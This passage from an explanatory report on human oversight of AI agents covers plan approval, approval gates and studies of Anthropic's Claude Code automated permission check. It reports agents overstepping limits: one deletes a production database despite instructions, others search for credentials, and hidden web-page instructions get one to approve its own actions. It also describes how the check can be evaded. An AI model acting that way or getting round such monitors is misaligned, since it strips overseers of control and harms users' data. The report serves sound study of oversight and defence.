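Users often edited the plan before work began, usually to add personal preferences that the agent couldn't have guessed. But the plans were short, with a median of two steps in three of the four benchmarks that the researchers used to test the system. In one of their examples, a user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers, and the plan is to find the papers and then make the spreadsheet. Someone reviewing that plan can catch a misunderstanding about the task but learns very little about the method. The agent could also take several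 actions within a step, and change its approach if one failed, without returning to the user. A manager who approves "copy the customer tables" on such a system may unknowingly approve a change of copying tool.

Participants wanted to approve payments, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted an option besides yes and no. Three found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after asking for a change, although that approval is the only chance to see whether the agent understood the request.

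Interrupting the agent requires close attention. In one set of benchmark runs, the system's messages and actions typically came about five seconds apart, and the participants had three tasks to follow. One participant said that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose". Another found it hard to work out what the agent had done if he didn't check immediately.

Reviewing the result takes the least time, but it is easy to do carelessly. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust the answer anyway. Someone who saw only the final figure would not have known where the prices came from.

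### Planning together with the agent

In Magentic-UI, the user can edit the plan's steps directly or type comments. The agent then writes an updated plan, and they repeat this until the user accepts the plan. If the agent later decides it needs a new plan, it asks the user for approval.

To measure whether this helps, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 tasks from GAIA, the benchmark that PreFlect's developers also used. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 30.3% of the tasks alone. It completed 42.6% when the simulated user ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% when the simulated user ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written solution plan for each task. The agent asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks with the stronger model and 10% with the plans. The researchers take this as a sign that a little human feedback can improve results a lot.

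The 51.9% deserves some suspicion because some of the gain may come from a well-informed simulated user answering the question rather than improving the plan. When the agent produced no final answer, which happened in 18% of the tasks, the simulated user gave one instead. The solution plans also often contained the correct answer, and the simulated user revealed it in 6% of the tasks where the agent gave a final answer, despite instructions not to. The results don't show how much of the gain came from these answers and how much from better plans.

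The 12 human participants gave the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, though only five said they would like to use it frequently. Mozannar and colleagues did not measure whether the system helped participants get more done, and say that doing so would take long-term controlled trials.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gives the user a larger share of the work. It is built for scientists who need to search and summarise research papers. The plan appears as a list inside the scientist's own document, with each step assigned to either the scientist or the agent. The scientist can run one step, correct its output, change the next step and continue, much as a programmer runs a code notebook one cell at a time. If an edit makes later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them. For example, it would replace a search that starts from a set of papers if the previous step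 now produces a list of authors.

In a lab study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat, but their ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15, so they left most of the agent's proposals unchanged. With Cocoa, they spent 33.6% of their time just reading output, compared with 54.1% with the chat, and a larger share changing it.

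This is decent evidence that people feel more in control when they can edit a plan as the work proceeds, but not that they do better research. The chat window had no editable plan, so the advantage could have come from seeing a plan, editing it, or going back and forth between planning and doing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with an editable plan shown before work starts would help isolate the cause.

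Seven of the participants then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week. In the lab, most had assigned every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they had little time. In their projects, they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and close reading. Some also wanted to save the steps that Cocoa had replaced, because the old results were still useful.

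A 2026 system called AMBIPOM tests what an edit does to the rest of a plan. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, show the plan as a diagram of connected steps. The user can change a step by hand, ask a language model to revise a selected part, or ask it to rewrite everything. The researchers damaged correct plans for 50 arithmetic problems in known ways and told the model how to repair them:

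- When the model rewrote the whole plan, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time.
- When it revised only the selected part without seeing the rest, they did so 54.5% of the time.
- Showing it the rest of the plan raised this to 65.7%.

The difference was especially large when the plan lacked a step. In those cases, rewriting the whole plan succeeded 86% of the time, while revising only the selected part succeeded 12.8% of the time.

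But a complete rewrite can change steps that nobody asked the model to touch. In the researchers' larger set of plans, complete rewrites changed up to about 3% of the other steps, depending on the kind of repair, while revising only the selected part changed none of them. If the manager asks for one correction and receives a new plan, she has to reread all of it, or at least see every difference marked. She has less to check if the agent changes only the part she selected, but the plan is more likely to fail.

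The same researchers asked 13 employees of an industry lab to repair faulty plans. Ten preferred to inspect and correct a plan before running it, and three ran it early to see what failed. As the sessions went on, participants checked intermediate results less carefully, which He and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

Microsoft has also released a successor to Magentic-UI, described in Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* (2026). It runs on small models, plans step by step, and still pauses for approval at critical points such as payments and logins. After experience with an earlier model, the developers adjusted these pauses so that they no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* product page still lists joint planning as a feature, but an agent that plans one step at a time has less of a plan to show at the start, so the user may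 depend more on the later pauses. Microsoft Research says that user studies shaped the new interface but gives no results from them.

### A gate and an instruction to ask

PocketOS told its agent not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, and the agent deleted the database anyway. With an approval gate, the surrounding software blocks the action until a person responds, whatever the model outputs.

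In Magentic-UI, the model that coordinates the work has a written instruction to try everything else before asking the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording by informal trial because they had no clear measure of when to interrupt the user. The instruction works only if the model detects that it is stuck, and agents often miss faults that produce no error message.

Separately, every action passes through what the researchers call an action guard. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. The software always asks for the user's approval before an irreversible action, such as uploading a file, but not before one that never is, such as scrolling. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether to ask.

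*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) supports moving such controls out of the model, as part of a broader argument that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the software around a model rather than the model itself. The action guard only partly does this, because it still relies on a model's judgement for button clicks. AWS warns against leaving that decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the request, since a malicious web page could mislead it into treating a dangerous action as harmless. AWS recommends using fixed rules for the final decision.

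Fixed rules cover only the actions somebody thought to list. A rule that blocks the command for deleting a table does not stop a call that wipes the storage volume holding that table, and PocketOS lost its data through such a call.

The agent must also be unable to answer on the person's behalf. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attack scenarios on Magentic-UI, including web pages with hidden instructions, and none succeeded against the default settings. Those settings combined approvals with an isolated browser and restricted access to files, so the result can't be attributed to approvals alone. When the researchers switched the protections off, hidden instructions got the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. Approving an action must therefore require a login that the agent doesn't have and can't obtain.

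### What the proposal has to show

A gate guarantees that someone answers, but not that they understand the question. Suppose the agent wants to delete the old table, and the manager's phone shows only the command and the choice "allow" or "deny". She could reasonably take it for the cleanup that she approved on Friday. A proposal that she could actually judge would look more like this:

```
Target:         table customers_old, production server
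Current state:  48,210 records here, 31,900 in the new table
                (counted at 00:12)
Exact change:   delete customers_old and every record in it
Reason:         disk is 97% full; the copy needs more space
How to undo:    not possible; no separate backup found
```

The second line is enough to stop her from approving the deletion, because it shows that the new table is missing a third of the customers. The line also has a timestamp, so the software can count the records again before it acts. Naming the target would have helped at PocketOS, where the task was in the test environment but the deletion was in production. Giving the reason lets her look for another solution. If the agent only needs space, she can reject the deletion and continue the move with a bigger disk.

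AWS recommends showing reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the relevant data sources and the potential consequences. Cloudflare recommends showing exactly what the action will do, including all the values the agent will pass to the tool. Neither mentions how to undo the action, although reviewers could use that information to judge how much care the decision needs, because they can approve a doubtful step quickly if they can reverse it later.

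The software should fill in the form's target, current state and exact change directly from the systems involved, because an agent that has lost track of its work will confidently describe the wrong state. The agent has to supply the reason, which the manager should treat as a claim. The manager should also treat "restore from backup" as a claim until somebody has checked that the backup exists and is stored where the deletion won't reach it.

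The plan and the agent's reasoning have to be short. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study found the agent's written reasoning too long, and five complained of wordy plans that packed several ideas into one step. AWS suggests highlighting the main factors and letting the reviewer open the complete record. Packing several changes into one step is a more serious fault than length, because the reviewer can give only one answer for the whole step. If the agent proposes to "copy the undamaged tables and remove the old one", the manager can't approve the copy without also approving the deletion.

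## How well people and automated checks catch harmful actions

A clear proposal helps only if the manager reads it and rejects it when the action is harmful. The catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops, measures how well this works. Researchers can't calculate it from ordinary usage records, because they don't know how many of the approved actions were harmful. They have to plant harmful actions and count how many the reviewer stops.

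Anthropic wanted to know whether an automated check would do better than users answering permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. The check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, uses a second model to allow or block each action in place of a person. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most new sessions.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

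The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands each caught that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

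If a block by either the testers or the check had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only six more than the check alone, so adding a person would have gained almost nothing. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the check also blocked. At that rate, they would have caught about 17 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, instead of six. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

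The testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, compared with about 17% early on, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop may be due to tiredness or habit, but it may also reflect which testers got that far, since those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. The announcement doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random.

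With 1,053 testers, chance could move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way. The study's funding and design raise bigger doubts. Anthropic sells the product, paid for the study and published the result in an announcement promoting the feature that performed better. The testers had no stake in the code, and clicking "allow" would not have harmed any customers. A manager might be much more careful with a command that would delete her own firm's records. She would have to be enormously more careful to match the automated check, but the study can't rule that out.

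The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands either, or give the number of harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so readers can't judge the 89% without some idea of how often the check blocks harmless ones.

### How the automated check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, explains which actions are checked. The agent can read and search files without a check, since this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. Shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project are all checked.

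A model first decides whether to allow the action, answering only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before giving a final answer. It applies more than 20 rules against harms such as destroying data, sending data outside the firm and weakening security, then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of code branches.

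Anthropic built the check partly to block agents from searching for other credentials after a login error. The PocketOS agent did something close to this.

The model that makes these decisions receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent's arguments couldn't lead to a bad decision. It removed the results because files and web pages can contain hidden instructions.

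The failed database copy shows the drawback of this. Suppose the manager's instructions on Friday listed "delete the old table" as the last step. At midnight, the check finds a deletion and a message from the user that seems to permit it. It could infer from the earlier commands that the agent hasn't compared the two databases yet. But it couldn't detect that the new table holds only 31,900 of the 48,210 records, because that count came from a tool. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it examined the check's misses. In most of them, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

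Anthropic tested this version on real and synthetic actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick first answer only | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

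The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more harmful actions. The 17% is the most relevant miss rate for an agent that is trying to help and goes too far, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It is consistent with the check's 11% miss rate in the tester study, because the commands in that study were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that oversteps often appears to be solving the problem sensibly.

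A false alarm rarely stops the work. The agent gets the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the block. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running without an interface for asking, the software ends the run.

This hand-back rule counts blocks, so it can't respond to a harmful action that the check has allowed. Suppose an agent keeps proposing variants of the same dangerous step, and the check has an 89% chance of catching each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching three in a row is 0.89³, or about 70%. In the other 30% of cases, a variant gets through before anyone asks the manager. This is only an illustration, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and most agents will probably change course after a block. But a firm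 that relies on the rule still faces the risk that repeated attempts can get a harmful action past the check.

### Harm in real sessions

Besides the planted commands, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity.

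Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Anthropic reports a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested.

These figures are weaker evidence than the tester study because they are shares of flagged sessions, which would mislead if the safety system flagged one kind of session more readily. For example, using invented numbers, if it flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 sessions under the check, serious harm would occur in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 checked sessions, reversing the ranking.

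The sessions also weren't assigned at random. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow this advice, the manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can do serious damage. The grades came from a model, and the announcement doesn't give that model's error rate.

### Outside tests of the check

Two outside firms tested the check with or for Anthropic. One, the AI safety company Apollo Research, planted synthetic attacks in records of coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the check, and the share of all the attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The check also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld, so the gains weren't limited to the examples Anthropic had used.

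Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions hidden in a web page or other outside material. None of the 720 attempts succeeded while the check was on. But with the check off and no permission prompts, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence about what the check added.

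In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than asking people to confirm every few steps. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He also describes an attack that he doesn't see how any version of the check could stop. A software package tells the agent to fetch files with a second package before running its tests. The command looks ordinary, but the second package steals the user's data.

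Independent researchers have found weaknesses in how the check judges what the user permitted and how it recognises what a command will do. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on 128 requests that left the target, extent or risk of the job unclear. The check missed roughly four-fifths of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason is that it does not review edits to project files, which made up over a third of all the actions that changed something. Agents that lacked the usual command for a job often got the same effect by editing a file. But the check also missed most of the unauthorised actions that it did review, and blocked nearly a third of the permitted ones.

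Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. They deliberately chose unclear requests, so their miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. No people reviewed the same actions, so the study can't show whether a person would have done better. The result fits a warning in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the check may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. For example, if a manager writes only "move the customer records this weekend," the check has little basis for judging the agent's decision to leave some of them out.

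The other weakness is that a command's text may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked the agent to update a database by running `make migrate`. That command runs whatever instructions the project's files attach to it, and in this case those instructions also deleted three tables. Claude Code's check allowed the command because the user had requested exactly that. A person shown only the command would have had no better reason to refuse it.

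Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the system and then shows a model what changed. In the example, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Caper blocked the command, undid the deletion and told the agent why. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

The researchers built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, each paired with a harmless twin that used the same request and the same command. They ran a cheaper agent than Anthropic's own, and replaced the model inside Claude Code's check with one from OpenAI:

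| Arrangement | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's check, with the substituted model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer, without seeing the effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Stricter judgement alone doesn't solve the problem. Without the effects, Caper's reviewer avoided most of the harm only by also blocking more than half of the harmless twins.

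Wu, Chen and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, so they have an interest in the outcome. The differences were much smaller on 682 tasks from a benchmark by other researchers. Harm occurred in 19.7% of those tasks without approval, 14.8% with Claude Code's check and 6.7% with Caper. The results also don't measure Claude Code as Anthropic sells it, because the tests used a substituted model.

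Caper can only observe and undo what happens inside the isolated copy. At PocketOS it would have cut off the agent's call to the cloud provider and reported the attempt, but it could not have shown what the call would delete.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

The low human catch rate is consistent with an argument made by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating a process leaves people with the jobs they are worst prepared for, watching a system that nearly always works and taking over when it fails. Laboratory research on vigilance had already shown that even motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators' skills also fade without regular use, although taking over usually demands more skill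 than normal operation.

Bainbridge also pointed out that if a firm gives a decision to a computer because the computer decides faster and takes more into account, a person can't check it in real time by making the decision herself. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Permission prompts keep a person busier than a control room does, but the rarity of harm causes much the same problem. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a developer answers 50 a day. She would see a harmful one about once a month, after hundreds of prompts where "allow" was correct. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists declining vigilance after repeated accurate outputs as one way human review fails. An automated check that caught 89% of the harmful actions would make harm rarer still for whoever reviews the actions it allows, since only about one in 9,000 of those would be harmful.

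Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, can lead to two kinds of error. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The manager commits an error of commission if she approves the deletion because the agent calls the old table redundant, and an error of omission if she never counts the customers because the agent reported no fault.

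*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, people don't consult contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The Magentic-UI participant who knowingly trusted an unofficial website's ticket prices came close to the strong form. Showing more facts on the prompt helps against the weak form, but someone who already knows the facts needs a reason to act on them.

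Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti discuss found that people trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify or when the system is usually right. Explanations don't reliably fix this, because complicated ones give the reader more work and simple ones can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to verify the output themselves, a step that a quick "allow" button lets them skip.

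Reviewing an agent's code carefully or knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make developers check its actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%).

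People who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. Still, a survey can't settle the cause, and the answers are self-reports from people who volunteered through social media or a paid panel. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action, such as destructive commands, without proper checking.

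Many users bypass approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the actions went through automatically, for example because the user had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. Some reports involved both problems.

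According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of the users who run it from the command line have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Without an automated check, these people would often have no check at all. When Anthropic introduced its automated check, it called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement over no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

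### Rejected plans and rejected actions

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, but neither figure measures what share of harmful plans or actions people catch.

A low rejection rate, such as the 3%, may mean that there is little to reject. If 997 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will reject only 0.3% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The planted command does show that people approve dangerous commands too, because the right answer in that case is known.

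The 39% is just as hard to interpret. A user may reject a plan because it would destroy something, because it tests the code in the wrong order, or because she has since thought of a better idea. She may also just want to add a preference, as the Magentic-UI participants often did. Such a rejection improves the result without catching an error. People who ask for a plan before work starts may be the ones who most want to change it.

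People approve nearly every action but send back two plans in five, which suggests that they haven't stopped exercising judgement in general. Users see plans less often than permission prompts, and they know better than the agent whether a plan matches what they want. The rejection rate doesn't show whether they would also notice a dangerous step in a plan. Testing that would require a version of the tester study in which some plans contain one harmful step and others are flawless, so that needless rejections can be counted too.

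### When a person and a machine do better together

In the tester study, the person and the check together stopped 943 commands, assuming that a block by either was final. If the person could overrule the check, the result would depend on whether she did so in the right cases, and research on other tasks suggests that people often don't.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their pooled standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

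Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

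This counts against letting a person overrule the check on routine permission prompts, where it did far better than the testers. The opposite may hold for the skipped records, because the manager knows that the firm bills those customers on Monday, and a check that compares commands with general rules doesn't have that information. Pairs also tended to do worse when choosing between fixed options than when creating something. Answering "allow" or "deny" is a choice between fixed options, while writing a plan is closer to creating something.

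The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly concern advice on tasks like these, not control over an agent that acts. They also measure average performance, so a reviewer who causes ten short delays but prevents one deletion of the customer records might score poorly on accuracy and still be worth having.

The same researchers later built a system that repeats the analysis for generative AI and updates it as new experiments appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the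 task than when both worked on the whole task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In medicine, too, results appear to depend on how the person and the AI work together. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Most approval systems use a handover, since the agent finishes its proposal before the person sees it.

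In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the 2024 analysis understates how well human–AI pairs can do. Of its 74 papers, only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Pairs fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.17 without that feedback and beat it by 0.12 with feedback, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Those pairs fell short by 0.31 without feedback and came out ahead by 0.3 with it, again with wide uncertainty.

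None of the original studies varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference. Still, the objection applies with some force to permission prompts. Someone who wrongly approves an action may not find out for weeks, if at all, and someone who rightly refuses one seldom learns what it would have done. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, and approving it had no consequence they could learn from. A firm could plant harmless test prompts among the real ones and tell reviewers afterwards which they had missed. Before relying on this, the firm would need to measure whether reviewers catch a larger share of dangerous commands, and whether they also start refusing more of the commands they should allow.

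## What taking part in planning does to users' trust and results

Claude Code's users send back plans far more often than single actions, so planning may be where a person's judgement does the most good. If the manager had helped to write the plan on Friday instead of only approving it, the plan might have been better, and she might have known better whether to trust it. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested both possibilities and found little support for either on average. Some tasks went better when people took part, and others went worse. (The lead researcher, Gaole He, is not the He of the AMBIPOM study.)

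### Trust in good and bad plans

The researchers gave 248 people from an online panel six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan. An agent wrote a plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. About 60 people worked under each of four arrangements. In one, the agent did everything. In the others, the person could edit the plan, check and correct each action as it came up, or do both.

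Trust is calibrated if a person trusts a plan or result when it is right and distrusts it when it is wrong. To measure this, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, yes or no. The researchers also rated each plan's quality from 1 to 5. A participant scored 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or distrusting a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in every arrangement. Three of the agent's six plans had flaws, so someone who trusted all of them would also have scored 0.50, and the participants came close to doing that. Judging by the scores for each task, people who left everything to the agent trusted about 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the flawed ones. People who could edit the plans did little better, with average scores between 0.07 and 0.27 on the three tasks that began with flawed plans.

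He et al. suspect that the plans were too plausible. All had a clear numbered structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement.

The measure has a weakness, though. Participants were asked about the outcome but scored against the plan's rating, and the two could differ. The credit card plan was rated only 3 out of 5, yet the agent working alone reached the right result 78% of the time. The plan for Japan was rated 5, but the agent reached the right result 6% of the time. A participant who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would usually have been right about the outcome but would have scored zero on both.

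The researchers also compared people's trust in the execution with the actual result, which avoids this problem. Excluding cases where a participant's edits had made the plan worse, those scores were higher, at 0.64 to 0.66. Again, the arrangements did not differ significantly.

### Three tasks behind the average

The agent alone reached the right result in 54% of tasks, compared with 56% when people took part in both stages. This difference could easily be due to chance, but larger effects in opposite directions offset each other in the average. The table gives the share of participants whose task ended correctly.

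| Task | Agent alone | Person edits the plan | Person checks the actions | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (task 1) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarms (task 4) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (task 6) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions in one step, but the software allowed only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, while those who only checked the actions could see that a transaction was missing but had no way to add it. Even so, only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan ended with the right result.

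In the alarm task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday, except that Thursday's should move to eight in the evening. The agent's plan was already correct, so editing could not improve it, and the success rate fell by 20 percentage points when people edited the plan without checking the actions afterwards. He and colleagues don't explain what went wrong. But deleting a step was by far the most common use of the editing buttons across the study, and some participants complained that the plans were too detailed. Participants may have removed details that looked redundant but that the agent needed.

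The plan for Japan was also correct, but the agent then picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan could not prevent this error. Checking the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most people who could have caught the error still ended up with the wrong trip.

He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. The evidence is thin, because the gain was statistically significant only for the trip, and people who only checked actions did no better on average than the agent alone. Still, the agent often failed to carry out good plans. About a third of the 717 cases with a top-rated plan ended wrongly, nearly always because the agent gave an action the wrong details or failed to produce a valid action.

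Editing a plan helps when the plan is wrong and does some harm when it is right, so people benefit overall only if they can tell which is which. The participants mostly couldn't. The manager may do better with her own database than they did with someone else's errands, because she knows which customers the firm bills on Monday. But she has no similar advantage in judging whether the new copying tool needs a particular setting, and she could break a working plan by deleting one that looks unnecessary.

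### More work and less confidence

Taking part also made the tasks more tiring. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Checking actions affected how much effort people reported and how well they thought they had done. The researchers expected the study to take 30 minutes and paid people who both edited plans and checked actions for an extra ten minutes.

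People who edited plans were also less confident in the plans, and people who checked actions were less confident in the execution. Everyone readily trusted flawed plans, so some added doubt might have helped, but confidence did not fall selectively enough to make trust more accurate. A manager who does this extra work may become more doubtful of good plans as well as bad ones.

The participants had little reason to try harder. They earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and no other money or real holiday was at stake. They also couldn't return to the plan once execution began, even if an action revealed a mistake in it.

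*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) is more optimistic about taking part. It argues that people can base their trust on evidence if they can inspect, question and redirect the agent at every step, instead of judging a finished output. That would address the rigid division between planning and execution in He and colleagues' study. But inspecting each step only gives people the opportunity to calibrate their trust. People who checked every action in the earlier study had that opportunity too, and most of them missed the wrong itinerary.

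### Studies with newer models

The agent in *Plan-Then-Execute* ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, so its error pattern is out of date. A current agent should not be expected to pick the wrong itinerary 94% of the time, or to complete only half of a currency exchange because the software allows one action per step. But better models will not necessarily make it easier for people to recognise a plausible but flawed plan, and may make it harder by producing fewer and less obvious flaws.

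Two studies from 2026 used much newer models, though neither answers that question. One, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), had 24 people build spreadsheets with an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each person worked both with and without a planning mode, in which the agent asked clarifying questions and then showed an editable plan of at most seven short steps. Participants preferred the planning mode and made fewer corrections afterwards. The researchers found no notable difference in the finished spreadsheets, but a study this small could have missed a modest improvement in quality. The team works for Microsoft, which has since added the planning mode to Excel.

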